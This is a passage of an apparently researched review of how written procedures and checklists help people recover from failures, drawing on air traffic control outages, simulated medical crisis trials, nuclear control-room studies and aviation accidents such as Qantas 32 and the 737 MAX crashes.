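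Simulations can test whether a high score goes with good recovery, but this does not confirm the weight given to each factor. If traffic and training had large effects, an indicator could predict recovery fairly well even with the wrong weight for procedures. To find the right weight, researchers would have to vary the procedure while holding the other factors constant, the comparison already noted as missing.

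An indicator could still help a centre decide where to look first. For example, managers could find out before a failure that a proposed staffing change would make several factors worse at once. They would need to treat the score as a prediction of recovery, not a measurement of it.

### What retired controllers remember

Edwards and Lee, of NASA's Ames Research Center, asked experienced controllers how they had coped when things went wrong for *Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems*. A system degrades gracefully if it tolerates a failure by doing less, or doing it less well, instead of stopping. They thought earlier studies had concentrated too much on technology and neglected what controllers do to keep the system going.

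The researchers interviewed 12 retired controllers with an average of about 27 years' experience. The controllers first described real events and the strategies they had used. They then looked at a map of a sector containing 20 aircraft and considered several situations. In one, datalink, a system that carries messages between controllers and aircraft, had failed. In another, a thunderstorm reaching 40,000 feet blocked several traffic flows. A further situation combined the two. For each situation, the researchers asked how much traffic the sector could handle, how performance would change, and what a controller could do about it.

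The controllers distinguished foreseeable problems from unexpected ones. When forecasters expect a storm, supervisors may begin planning 24 hours ahead. A sudden radar failure leaves controllers very little time to respond, and it affects traffic directly if there is no working backup. One participant said that when parts of flight plan processing fail, "you have to sort of wing it".

A written procedure might give controllers some of the benefit of an expected event when an unexpected one occurs. Planners can't predict when the radar will fail, but they can decide beforehand what to do if it does, much as supervisors prepare for a storm. Edwards and Lee did not test this, and the participant who had to "wing it" may have had a procedure that did not help, or none at all.

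Their findings also suggest that a plan written for one problem may fall short when several occur together. Causes of trouble combined to produce larger effects, and some acted indirectly by increasing workload or fatigue. Suppose a centre's plan for lost datalink assumes that controllers will have time to give every instruction by voice. If a storm is also forcing them to redirect aircraft, pilots will need more instructions while each one takes longer to give. Controllers would then need to cut traffic earlier than the plan for either problem alone would suggest.

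The study had only 12 participants, all male volunteers who had worked in California, nine of them at the Oakland en-route centre. They recalled events from their careers or imagined how a scenario would unfold, and people may remember recoveries they handled well more readily than ones where they got lucky. The interviews are therefore better evidence of which strategies controllers know than of how reliably they use them.

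### Real outages

Official investigations describe events in more detail, but each covers a single recovery. In the summer of 1995, the US National Transportation Safety Board began a special investigation of repeated equipment outages at en-route centres. Its investigators interviewed more than 50 controllers and over two dozen managers, concentrating on the five centres with the oldest display computers.

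The NTSB's *Air Traffic Control Equipment Outages* (1996) describes an outage at the Chicago centre on 17 May 1995. The main computer system failed at 8:05 a.m., when the centre was controlling about 450 aircraft. After staff tried and failed to restore the system, air traffic managers stopped all departures nationwide for the centre's airspace. Controllers used a backup, the direct access radar channel (DARC), to keep the aircraft already in the air apart. DARC lacked some features of the main system, so the centre could handle less traffic with it.

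Engineers restored the main system at 9:10, and operations returned to normal by about 9:30. Correction therefore took 65 minutes, and the full return to normal took about 85. No controller reported a loss of standard separation, but several said that working on the backup was potentially unsafe. Their concern depended on how much traffic they had and how complicated their sector was.

All the controllers and the area manager said they had been very lucky. A busy period had ended at 8:00, just before the outage, and the weather was good. The next busy period would normally have begun at about 9:00, but the ban on departures prevented it.

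The Chicago case is good evidence for stopping traffic when a major system fails, but it does not show that controllers need a written procedure to think of doing so. A procedure might help more by setting a deadline, like the European centre's six minutes, because staff in Chicago tried to repair the system before anyone stopped departures. The account doesn't give the length of that delay, so nobody can calculate how much risk a deadline would have removed.

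In a much more dangerous earlier incident, on 2 June 1987, a passenger aircraft and a US Air Force aircraft nearly collided at about 33,000 feet, east of Casper, Wyoming. Hardware trouble at the Denver centre had forced controllers to use DARC often for several days. Traffic in the sector was heavy and extremely complex, and a trainee was controlling it under an experienced controller's supervision. The trainee gave the military crew an ambiguous instruction, which they misunderstood. The controllers then turned their attention to other aircraft.

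A conflict alert on the main system could have warned the controllers, but DARC did not provide one. The controllers noticed that the aircraft had come too close and told both to turn, but the passenger aircraft's pilot reported that the two would have collided if he had not seen the other aircraft and taken evasive action. He said they passed no more than 1,000 feet apart at the same altitude. The NTSB named the partial failure of the radar system, excessive workload and the missing conflict alert as factors.

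This incident complicates the reassuring account from the European interviews, in which controllers could recall no loss of separation caused by a system failure. It also shows that a centre can carry out its first mitigation and still be at risk. The Denver controllers had a working backup and had used it several times that week, so switching to it was probably easier than working for days with less protection. A procedure for that period might limit traffic, suspend on-the-job training in busy sectors, or assign an extra person to look for conflicts. The investigators' account does not establish whether Denver had such rules or whether they would have prevented the incident.

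In its wider investigation, the NTSB listed controllers' lack of proficiency with one of the backup computer systems among its safety concerns. Several years later, European staff also told interviewers that they had too little practice. Both sources indicate that staff can have a backup system without being competent to use it. However, both rely heavily on what staff said about their own work, and neither measured how much practice or written instructions improved recovery.

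The American investigators also found problems that no instruction to controllers could solve. The oldest display computers were more than 30 years old, with brittle wiring and almost no support from the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control, had reduced its ability to maintain them because it expected a new system to replace them, but the replacement programme ran into delays and excessive costs. Skilled technicians were retiring, and several centres no longer had technicians on every shift, so at times nobody qualified was there to follow a repair procedure.

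Investigators considered failures of backup power more important than failures of the old computers, because a backup power failure could affect every electrical system in a centre. Good procedures for losing one display system would cover only part of such an event, since controllers might also lack the radios, telephones or lights that those procedures depend on.

NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, had a disruption on 7 December 2013 that began with overnight work on a voice communication system. In its report on the disruption, NATS (2014) stated that its general fallback is to preserve safety above all else and to give up capacity if necessary, which it described as standard practice worldwide. After another failure a year later, NATS and the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK regulator, set up an independent enquiry. The CAA's *NATS System Failure 12 December 2014*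 (2015) covers the recovery as well as the cause.

Reducing traffic protects passengers but makes the benefit of a procedure harder to see. If every centre stops enough traffic, a centre with a poor procedure may keep aircraft just as far apart as a centre with a good one. Researchers would have to compare how quickly controllers reach a steady state, how hard they work, and how many flights they delay unnecessarily.

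They would also need to record how controllers work together. A review published by the National Academies credited past recoveries largely to duplicate equipment and to smooth communication among controllers and between controllers and pilots. Randall and Harper studied a London centre in 1995 and observed that some of this communication happens without anyone sending a message. Controllers worked in ways that neighbours could see, checked one another's paper strips, and pointed out important changes. Shorrock and Straeter report the researchers' concern that new systems could interfere with this. If a centre replaced its paper strips, it might recover less well even with the same written procedure, because fewer people could spot a colleague's mistake.

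## When the failure is the one the procedure describes

Medical researchers have made the comparison that is missing in air traffic control. They put teams through simulated emergencies, gave only some of them a crisis checklist, and counted the steps each team missed. The checklists covered the emergencies the teams faced, and in some trials the researchers picked out the right checklist for the team. These conditions favor a written procedure, so the results probably show close to the most it can do.

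The trials studied medical emergencies rather than automation failures, which limits how far their results carry over. A team treating a patient whose heart has stopped is already working by hand, as it does every day, and its monitors still work. A controller whose radar fails loses the main source of information about the traffic, and may have been out of the loop beforehand. The team also has only one patient, whereas the controller may have twenty aircraft to watch while reading. The trials can therefore show whether a document helps trained people remember steps and divide them up under stress, which both kinds of emergency require, but not whether it makes up for lost information or rusty manual skills.

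### Missed steps in the operating room

For *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (2013), Arriaga and colleagues recruited 17 operating-room teams from a teaching hospital and two community hospitals in the Boston area. The teams managed 106 simulated crises, including several kinds of cardiac arrest. Each team had a booklet of checklists for half of its crises, chosen at random, and worked from memory for the rest. Because every team worked both ways, differences in skill between teams are unlikely to explain the result.

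Teams working from memory missed 23% of the critical steps, and teams with the checklists missed 6%. After Arriaga and colleagues adjusted for the hospital, the type of crisis, and the effects of learning and fatigue, the risk of missing a step with a checklist was 0.28 times the risk without one (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42).

Senior doctors and trainees both took part, and every team did better with the checklists than without them. This is what the procedure view predicts for a known failure, and it suggests that the checklists helped more than just a few weak teams.

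Reviewers disagree about how far to trust the trial. Corazza, Fiorese and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of cognitive aids on resuscitation performance in in-hospital cardiac arrest*, judged that only two of the 16 studies they reviewed, including this one, were not at high risk of bias. Nabecker, Nation and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive aids used in simulated resuscitation*, rated it as high risk. All trials of this kind are weakened by the fact that people know whether they have been given a checklist and may try harder when they have one.

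### Larger effects, smaller effects and none

*Medical crisis checklists in the emergency department* (Dryver, Lundager Forberg and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of checklists in four working emergency departments in Sweden. The 41 teams were on duty at the time and worked in their own resuscitation rooms. In each simulation, a team treated a manikin for one of eight conditions, such as septic shock or poisoning with a heart drug, and had to find its own equipment and medicines. Half of the 76 simulations used a checklist, shown on a screen that the whole team could see.

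For each condition, the researchers had identified seven to ten necessary treatments. Teams gave a median of 38.8% of them within 15 minutes without a checklist and 85.7% with one. The median share they missed was therefore about 61% without a checklist and 14% with one, a much larger difference than in the operating room.

The researchers attribute the large effect to the difficulty of the later treatments. They had chosen conditions in which patients can fail to respond to the usual first treatment. The doctor ordered the standard first treatments in all but three of the 76 simulations, so teams rarely needed a checklist for those. The gap between teams with and without a checklist became statistically clear after seven minutes. By ten minutes, teams without a checklist had almost stopped adding treatments, while teams with one kept adding them until the end. Twelve simulations without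 a checklist and four with one ended because the team could think of nothing else to do.

In 26 of the 38 simulations without a checklist, the team consulted a pocketbook, the internet or another familiar aid. The trial therefore compared general reference material with a checklist written for that department, which listed the local names of medicines, where to find them and how to give them.

The benefit did not depend on how experienced the senior doctor was, but this is only weak evidence against the expertise view. Of the 31 doctors, 25 were residents, who are still training in their specialty, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of experience.

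Other trials found smaller benefits. In *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids*, 80 teams of residents managed 240 simulated emergencies. Access to aids reduced missed steps by 9 percentage points, or 15% in relative terms, which implies a fall from about 60% of steps to about 51%. Among teams that followed the trial's plan, the reduction was 17 points. The larger figure may be closer to the effect of using an aid, but teams that choose to use one may also be better organised.

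Dryver, Knutsson and colleagues (2021), in *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, tested the same idea in 22 primary care centres in southern Sweden, where 347 staff carried out 100 simulations. The two scenarios were a coma caused by low blood sugar and a severe allergic reaction leading to cardiac arrest. According to Nabecker and colleagues, checklists made no difference to whether staff carried out the emergency treatments. Staff with a checklist gave adequate glucose sooner, after a median of 632 seconds instead of 756, but they were no faster at the other nine treatments. Even if checklists had no effect, ten independent comparisons would produce one result this strong about a quarter of the time.

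The same lead researcher ran both Swedish trials, so the contrast between them is informative. In the emergency-department paper, Dryver and colleagues point out that staff must know when a treatment is needed, find the drug or equipment, be able to deliver the treatment and feel authorised to do so. If any of these is missing, the patient goes untreated. A checklist mostly helps with the first, and with the second if it gives locations. Primary care staff seldom meet such emergencies and may have lacked things that a checklist could not supply, though the trial did not establish this.

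A printed card did not reduce errors in a trial by Corazza, Arpone and colleagues (2023), *Effectiveness of a Novel Tablet Application in Reducing Guideline Deviations*. They randomly assigned 100 teams of Italian medical residents to manage a child's cardiac arrest with a tablet app, with the American Heart Association's printed pocket card, or with neither. They scored 15 actions and counted an error if a team omitted one, did it wrongly or did it late. Teams with the app made 3.4 errors on average, teams with the card made 6.4, and teams with neither made 6.0. The difference between the card and neither was small enough to be chance.

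The table shows these results on a common scale, but the starting levels are not comparable between trials because the scenarios differed and some researchers counted late actions as errors.

| Trial | Document | Steps missed or wrong per 100, without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriaga and colleagues, operating rooms | Booklet of checklists | 23 | 6 |
| Dryver and colleagues, emergency departments | Checklist on a shared screen | 61 | 14 |
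| *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids* | Cognitive aids | about 60 | about 51 |
| Corazza and colleagues, child's cardiac arrest | Tablet app | 40 | 23 |
| Corazza and colleagues, child's cardiac arrest | Pocket card | 40 | 43 |
| Dryver and colleagues, primary care | Checklist | No difference in whether staff treated the patient | |

### What the reviews add

Pooled trial results confirm that cognitive aids usually help but do not establish by how much. *Cognitive aids in the management of clinical emergencies*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a review of 13 randomised trials. Across them, aids cut missed steps from 43% to 11% and improved teamwork scores.

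In their 2022 review, Corazza and colleagues combined eight studies of simulated cardiac arrest in adults. Because the studies scored performance differently, they expressed the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary between teams. Teams with any aid scored 1.16 standard deviations higher than teams without one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average team with an aid would score higher than about 88 out of 100 teams without one. The confidence interval, 0.64 to 1.69, corresponds to a range of 74 to 95 teams.

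The separate estimates for paper and electronic aids are hard to reconcile. Compared with no aid, the gain was 1.54 for paper and 1.00 for electronic aids, but when researchers compared the two directly, electronic aids outperformed paper by 1.87. The estimates come from largely different studies, with different scenarios and scores, so none reliably predicts how much a new document would help in a new setting.

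Nabecker and colleagues carried out their review for the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation, which assesses the evidence behind resuscitation guidelines. They found 29 studies, all simulations, which they thought were too different to combine. Most outcomes favoured the aids when health professionals used them, but a poster for reviving newborn babies made no difference. Neither did a checklist or an app for the quality of chest compressions on children. The reviewers rated most of the evidence as very low certainty, mainly because of bias, small numbers and the lack of real patients. They still suggest that professionals use cognitive aids during resuscitation.

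They advise against aids for untrained members of the public. In two trials, lay rescuers with an aid took significantly longer to begin chest compressions. In a third, they were slower to begin compressions and to call the emergency services. Some aids improved other parts of the rescue, but delay does a lot of harm to a patient whose heart has stopped. Professionals already know each step and use the aid as a reminder, but a lay rescuer may be learning the task from it while the patient waits.

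### Effects on time to treatment

Aids prevent omissions more consistently than they save time. In the emergency departments, the checklist neither delayed nor sped up the first treatments. Teams using Corazza's tablet app called for help after a median of about 89 seconds, compared with more than four and a half minutes without it, but most other critical actions took just as long. The researchers thought team leaders might have needed more practice with the app.

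*Augmented Reality–Guided Decision Support in Simulated Pediatric Cardiac Arrest* reports a similar pattern. This trial of 18 teams compared pocket cards with guidance displayed over the user's view of the room. Teams with the displayed guidance were not significantly faster to give the first dose of epinephrine (adrenaline), but they kept closer to the recommended intervals between doses.

The gain in speed is clearer for the single decision to cut an airway through the front of a patient's neck, which anaesthetists have to do when they cannot get air into the lungs by other means. *Emergency Airway Management*, a review, describes a study by Zasso and colleagues in which people with a visual aid reached this decision 8.5 seconds sooner on average.

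If the same pattern holds in a control room, a written procedure would help more with steps due over the next ten minutes, such as restricting traffic and telephoning neighbouring centres, than with separating two aircraft that will meet in one minute.

### Scoring the steps that are on the list

The most serious objection to these trials is that the researchers often score the same steps that are printed on the checklist. Dryver and colleagues acknowledge that their design "may seem tautological", but they defend it.

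They first reply that the result could have gone the other way, because teams might have already known the steps, or the checklist might not have dealt with what made the crisis hard. This is a good reply, because the primary care trial and the pocket card both produced null results, so printing a step evidently does not guarantee that people will carry it out.

The second reply is that the steps come from treatment guidelines, not the researchers' preferences. Dryver and colleagues took their treatments from authoritative sources, and four specialists in emergency medicine agreed to them. This is a reason to think that completing more steps is good for patients. It does not show that every step matters equally, although a simple count gives them equal weight. In the cardiac arrest trial, sliding a rigid board under the patient counted as much as giving the first dose of epinephrine correctly.

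That trial avoids part of the objection. The app and the card were based on the same association's guidelines, so access to the steps alone can't explain why only the app reduced errors. But the developers designed the app to prevent the mistakes that teams had made most often in earlier simulations, and the score covered many of the same mistakes. Some of the largest gains came on these items. For example, 63% of teams with the app called the emergency team within a minute, compared with 3% in each of the other groups. The quality of chest compressions, which the app wasn't designed to improve, stayed the same.

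Measures that do not come from the printed steps are more persuasive. In the emergency-department trial, reviewers noted 15 dangerous or inappropriate treatments, 14 of them without a checklist. Fifteen is a small number, and the checklists included warnings about when not to give a treatment, but a team could not have achieved this result by ticking off items.

In the Italian trial, the simulated child's heart restarted for 78% of teams with the app, 29% with the card and 18% with neither. The simulation restarted the heart when a team had completed certain tasks correctly, so these figures, like the step count, measure completed steps rather than patient outcomes. Corazza and colleagues left them out of their planned outcomes for that reason.

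### What happens to real patients

Nabecker and colleagues searched for studies of cognitive aids during real resuscitations and found none, so nobody has shown that patients in cardiac arrest are more likely to survive if the team has an aid. Such studies are hard to run because these emergencies are rare and unpredictable, and researchers would find it ethically difficult to withhold a checklist they believe is useful.

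The evidence that following the steps improves survival is indirect. Corazza and colleagues cite studies in which fewer patients survived when resuscitation teams departed further from the guidelines. This could be because the steps matter, or because the sickest patients, who are more likely to die anyway, are also the hardest to treat by the guidelines.

Checklists for routine procedures have been tested on real patients, with mixed results. Nabecker and colleagues cite evidence that surgical safety checklists reduce deaths and complications, but staff use these before and after planned operations, when there is time to read. *Impact of Checklist Implementation on Endotracheal Intubation‐Related Complications in Critically Ill Adults* describes an intensive care unit that introduced a checklist for putting a breathing tube into a patient's airway. Staff then more often used a recommended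 way of supplying oxygen during the procedure, but the researchers could not show that immediate complications, such as low oxygen or low blood pressure, became less common. Counting the steps staff complete therefore cannot rule out that a checklist changes what they do without measurably helping patients.

In interviews, staff who had used emergency manuals (collections of crisis checklists) in real operating-room crises reported better care and teamwork and no drawbacks. These accounts have no comparison group. In *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, Dryver, Olsson de Capretz and colleagues (2023) described a planned six-month study of a digital manual with real patients at the emergency department in Lund. They planned to record when and how teams used the manual and how it affected treatment.

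### What makes a document useful

The trials differ in so many ways that they rarely isolate the effect of a single document feature. A few comparisons do, and they suggest that how a team uses a document matters as much as what is printed on it.

Burden and colleagues used simulated emergencies to test whether it helps to have one person read the procedure aloud, and *The impact of a smartphone‐based cognitive aid on clinical performance* summarises their results. Some team leaders received only cards with the treatment steps, while others also had a medical student to read the cards to them. Two thirds of the leaders without a reader read the card silently, stopped talking to their team while they read, and soon put the card back on the cart. Teams with a reader carried out significantly more of the critical actions.

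This may explain some of the success in the Swedish emergency departments, where a nurse or medical secretary managed the checklist and everyone could see it on a large screen. The researchers suggest that this arrangement helped team members check one another's work and go ahead with an unfamiliar treatment, but they did not test the screen and the assigned role separately. The finding supports the control-room practice Shorrock and Straeter described, in which support staff look up the procedure while the controller keeps talking to aircraft.

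Layout probably explains why the pocket card did so badly. The card shows the whole treatment plan on one page, so the reader has to work out which part applies now and find the place again after each interruption. The app gave the team leader one set of actions at a time. Leaders who used it reported lower mental demand than leaders in the other two groups, but some missed seeing the whole plan and worried that following the app would distract them from the overall situation. The developers later added the full flowchart and suggested giving the app to someone other than the leader.

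In one trial that Nabecker and colleagues reviewed, teams with a long checklist carried out the procedure better than teams with a short one or none, although their chest compressions were no better. A short checklist is quicker to read but leaves the team more to remember. One trial is not enough to determine the best length, which probably depends on how well the team knows the steps that a short checklist omits.

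People don't need to have practised with a document to benefit from it when someone else has already found the right page. Teams in the emergency departments had never seen the checklists before the study and had only a brief demonstration, yet they improved greatly. A document helps less when people know the emergency well. In another trial in the same review, anaesthesia residents whose computer prompted them with the next step did about as well as those without prompts on familiar emergencies, and better on less familiar ones. Controllers rarely practise system failures, so this evidence suggests they have more to gain from a document than people who handle the same problem every week.

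Aids can also do harm. Corazza and colleagues found one study in which teams with an aid interrupted chest compressions more often, and others in which users considered the aid distracting. In one study, half the participants feared that consulting an aid would look unprofessional. *Getting ON-TRAC, a team-centred design study of a reflexivity aid* lists further reports of people focusing on the aid and overlooking what was in front of them, or selecting the wrong aid. In the trial with 80 teams of residents, teams selected the wrong aid in 4% of cases. Trials in which the researcher selects the checklist cannot detect this error.

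### Paper and computer procedures in nuclear plants

Control-room crews in nuclear plants already work from written procedures, so researchers compare paper procedures with computer-based ones, rather than comparing a procedure with no procedure. A computer-based procedure can keep the operator's place and show only the steps that apply, much like the tablet app.

Le Blanc and Oxstrand, of Idaho National Laboratory, worked with people from the US nuclear industry to develop a prototype for computer-based procedures, which they evaluated in two studies. They concluded that such procedures may reduce errors but may also take longer to complete, though this conclusion doesn't establish the size of either effect. The trade-off is reasonable for a planned task, but in an emergency it depends on whether the plant can tolerate the delay.

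The NRC sponsored a study of adding a computer-based procedure system to a conventional control room. The researchers studied how individuals thought and how crews worked together during full-scale training simulations of plant disturbances. These simulations are much closer to a real automation failure than a manikin is. But the control room also received a new alarm system and a new graphic display at the same time, and these might have caused any change in the crews' performance.

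In another NRC project, researchers wanted to find out whether computer models of crews could give the regulator a technical basis for its decisions. They were not trying to choose between paper and screens. They used an experiment at North Carolina State University that included both paper and computerised procedures. They fitted a crew model to the results for paper, altered it to represent computerised procedures, and compared its predictions with what people had done.

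This work includes no nuclear equivalent of the operating-room trial. It supports the narrower conclusion that changing a procedure's medium can trade speed for accuracy even when the steps stay the same. Whatever the medium, the crew also has to decide whether the steps suit the plant's condition, which is harder when the signs are ambiguous.

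## When the failure does not match the procedure

The checklists in the medical trials covered every emergency that was tested. Outside a trial, operators sometimes face a failure that has no written procedure. Sometimes several procedures apply at once, and following one may interfere with another. Operators may also not use a suitable procedure because the symptoms lead them to a different one.

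### Three mismatches

Staff at the Bucharest control centre had to improvise one night in early 1999, when they accidentally crashed the system that processes flight data. Tony Licu, who later became head of a EUROCONTROL safety unit, described the event in HindSight. The system's database allowed at most nine points for a route through Romanian airspace, and staff had entered ten.

Because the night was just beginning, Licu and the head of software development had time to take a walk and think. They then called in as many colleagues as they could to write paper flight strips for the next day. Some staff tried to diagnose and restart the system while the rest began working by hand. The system was running again by midday.

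Planners are unlikely to write a procedure for a tenth route point, but one for losing flight data from any cause would have covered most of what Licu and his colleagues did.

On Qantas flight 32, in November 2010, the crew had too many procedures. An engine explosion had damaged so many systems that they spent about 50 minutes working through the electronic checklists. Each checklist dealt with one fault and could not allow for every combination of other damage. One called for moving fuel between tanks to correct an imbalance, but the crew decided against it because they did not know whether the fuel system was still intact. They could take the time because the aircraft was still controllable and five pilots were in the cockpit to share the work.

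The crews of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners faced symptoms that suggested procedures other than the one they needed. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. Both aircraft had a new automatic function, MCAS, that tilted the horizontal tail surface to push the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

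Boeing already had a procedure for a tail surface that moves by itself, called "runaway stabilizer", in which pilots use two switches to cut power to the motor. Pilots expected a runaway to be continuous, but MCAS moved the surface in bursts and paused when they corrected it. The false readings also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. The Lion Air captain repeatedly corrected the nose while the first officer searched the handbook, and neither used the switches. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

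A different crew had flown the same aircraft the day before, with the same fault and a third pilot in the cockpit. They used the switches and landed safely. The procedure could therefore work if someone connected it with what the aircraft was doing.

The Ethiopian crew had guidance that Boeing had issued after the first crash, and they did use the switches. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail surface by hand, which was the next step. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise and correct the movement quickly. Boeing had not tested this assumption with all the other alerts that a false sensor reading would set off.

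### What nuclear crews worked out for themselves

Each of these events shows how only one or two crews responded. In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, a study for the NRC, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) observed 22 crews facing the same mismatch on the training simulators of two nuclear plants. The crews included people working regular shifts and office staff who were keeping up their operating licences. Each plant ran its own versions of two emergencies, and the researchers analysed 38 cases from video recordings.

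The crews had to follow symptom-based procedures step by step. The researchers wanted to know whether successful crews needed to do anything more than read and carry out the steps, so they looked for everything crews did that no step required.

In one emergency, water leaked from the reactor's high-pressure cooling circuit into a low-pressure system that removes leftover heat. Some of the water flowed into a tank inside the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, and the tank burst. The early symptoms therefore looked like an ordinary leak inside the containment, and the procedures led crews to the steps for that kind of leak.

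At the first plant, those steps did not lead to the procedure for the actual leak. Crews eventually reached an instruction to "try and identify and isolate the leakage", with no details on how. Eight of the 11 crews found an explanation that fitted all the symptoms. Two others concluded there were two separate leaks, and one only suspected some problem in the low-pressure system.

Six crews were unaware that an alarm from the low-pressure system had sounded, among many others, shortly before the reactor shut down. Four of them identified the problem only after an instructor, playing a worker in another building, telephoned with the answer or a strong clue. By then a pipe had burst, and in a real plant it might have been too late to isolate the leak. Another of the six worked it out without a call by asking what could be filling the tank, tracing the pipes on a diagram, and finding the missed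 alarm on a printout.

The second plant's procedures did direct crews to the right procedure, but only from a step where they checked for radiation in a neighbouring building. The researchers timed the leak so that the radiation would appear after most crews had passed this step. Eight of the nine crews they analysed could not get to the right procedure by following the steps, and the rules for using the procedures gave them no reason to go back. Even with symptom-based procedures, these crews needed the symptoms to appear in the order the procedure writers had expected.

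All nine crews still found signs of trouble in the low-pressure system. Five had realised early that this was not an ordinary leak, because some symptoms were missing. Given how fast the reactor system was losing pressure, they expected the containment to be getting more humid, and it wasn't. To notice this, they had to know what an ordinary leak would look like.

In the other emergency, the plant lost the water supply to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. While trying to restore the supply, crews followed a step that required opening and closing a relief valve. The valve then leaked, although its indicator read "closed". The procedures gave no guidance on finding this leak, which was hard to spot because the crews were also cooling the reactor system, and cooling lowers its pressure just as a leak does.

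At the first plant, the procedures included a caution that crews might have to start safety injection if "conditions degrade". Safety injection pumps emergency water into the reactor system. Most crews did not realise that the caution left the decision to them, and they waited until conditions reached a limit stated elsewhere in the procedures. Few crews weighed the benefit of injection, which would have countered the effects of the leak, against the risk of delaying the return of water to the steam generators.

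At the second plant, crews restored the water supply by an unusual route and then returned to their earlier procedure. One step in that procedure was to close valves they had just opened, which would have cut off the water again. All eight crews that reached the step left the valves open. "We opened them intentionally, I am not going to close them again," one supervisor said. The guideline writers had foreseen this kind of conflict, and a background document told operators to use their judgement.

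A later step told crews to start safety injection if the pressure was below a set value. All seven crews that reached the step had pressure below that value, but they decided against injection because they thought their own cooling had caused the drop. Five were right. The other two still had a leaking valve and should have followed the step. One of these two crews started injection later, when they met another criterion. The other had only one member taking an active part, because the rest already knew the scenario.

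Those seven decisions illustrate Dekker's double bind. The crews all had the same reading and instruction, and they gave the same reason for departing from the instruction. Most consulted one another first, and some checked for other signs of a leak. Both steps were sensible but did not guarantee the right answer.

Crews that divided the work were also faster in the first emergency. In six crews, some members kept following the procedure while others looked for the leak. These crews took an average of 33 minutes to reach the procedure for cooling the plant down, compared with 52 minutes for ten crews that alternated between the two tasks. The difference was statistically significant, but crews chose for themselves how to work, so better crews may have been more likely to split up.

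In the first emergency at the first plant, five crews started with an implausible explanation, and three later replaced it with a better one. In all three crews, a different person proposed the better explanation. A procedure that assigns someone to question the diagnosis might therefore help, although the study did not test this.

Every crew in the study had procedures, so the results can't show how the crews would have managed without them. The researchers also designed the emergencies to expose gaps in the procedures, so the results don't measure how often such gaps occur in real emergencies.

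### Diagnostic rules and knowledge of the system

The crews in these simulators had to diagnose faults that their procedures did not lead them to. Researchers in process control, the running of industrial plants, have studied what kind of training prepares people for this, and the results of two of their experiments seem to conflict.

In *Diagnosis of plant failures from a control panel* (1977), Shepherd, Duncan and colleagues taught trainees to identify faults in a simulated chemical plant from its control panel readings. One group learned the theory of how the plant worked, another learned diagnostic rules, and a third learned neither. The groups did about equally well on faults they had met in training. On new faults, the trainees with diagnostic rules did best, and those with theory did no better than those with neither.

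Hockey, Sauer and Wastell, in *Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control*, gave two groups six hours of training on a simulated cabin air system. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) had used the same kind of simulation, which models the main parts of a spacecraft's life support system, in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*. One group's training emphasised knowledge of the system, and the other's emphasised procedures. Both groups then ran the system for three hours, with noise during the middle hour, and dealt with familiar and unfamiliar faults. Later research on pilot training cites the experiment as evidence that understanding a system is especially important in unusual situations.

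| | Shepherd, Duncan and colleagues | Hockey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Identify the fault from a control panel | Run the system for three hours and manage its faults |
| What the rules were | General rules for narrowing down the cause | Procedures for operating the system |
| What the theory was | An account of how the plant worked | Six hours of training that emphasised system knowledge |
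| What helped with unfamiliar faults | Diagnostic rules | Knowledge of the system, according to later research |

The results are compatible if the two experiments used different kinds of rule. A general diagnostic rule can work for faults its author never considered. For example, if a tank is filling up while little flows out of it, the outlet pump or valve has probably failed. Trainees can apply this rule to any tank in the plant. By contrast, "if pump 3 fails, open valve 12" does not help with pump 5 unless the operator understands why opening valve 12 worked.

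The tasks may also explain part of the difference. Trainees who only have to name a fault can succeed by narrowing down the possibilities. Operators who have to keep a system running must also predict what their actions will do to it, which probably requires knowing how its parts affect one another. Neither experiment compared general rules, fault-specific steps and system knowledge on the same task, so these explanations remain inferences.

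In *The effects of heuristic rule training on operator performance*, Sauer, Burkolter and colleagues studied rules of thumb as preparation for unfamiliar faults. Embrey (2009), in *A Human Factors Approach to Managing Competency in Handling Process Control Disturbances*, argues that plant training often fails to teach the skills for handling disturbances. He proposes collecting the strategies that experienced staff use, which could supply such rules.

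An organisation could put general rules like these into a written procedure, which would then record how experts search for a fault rather than what they did about a particular one. The nuclear crew who asked what could be filling the burst tank were using such a rule, and it would have helped the crews who never asked.

### Pilots and checklists that fit badly

*The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) argues that many emergencies do not fit the available checklists well. Crews may have to choose between checklists or combine them under time pressure, and they get little practice at this because training usually presents one clearly defined problem.

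Carim and colleagues found in *Using a procedure doesn't mean following it* (2016) that pilots cope by combining fragments of procedures with their own knowledge and what they see in the cockpit. This supports Dekker's description of a procedure as a resource for action. The finding doesn't establish that combining fragments is safer than following one procedure to the end, which would require comparing the outcomes.

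A checklist that appears automatically can make a misleading symptom more persuasive. In *Electronic checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) gave crews in a flight simulator conflicting signs of engine trouble. An electronic checklist that sensed the aircraft's condition led crews towards shutting down the first engine, but the engine instruments indicated that the second was more badly damaged. Of the crews with this checklist, 75% shut down the first engine, compared with 25% of the crews with a paper one.

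Crews with paper likely did better because they had to look at the instruments themselves, and so had more chance to notice the conflict. Their checklist did not contain better advice about which engine to shut down. This qualifies the favourable results for electronic aids in the medical trials, where the aid was right for the emergency. Software that selects the page saves time when it selects correctly, but users may then be less likely to check whether the page fits the failure.

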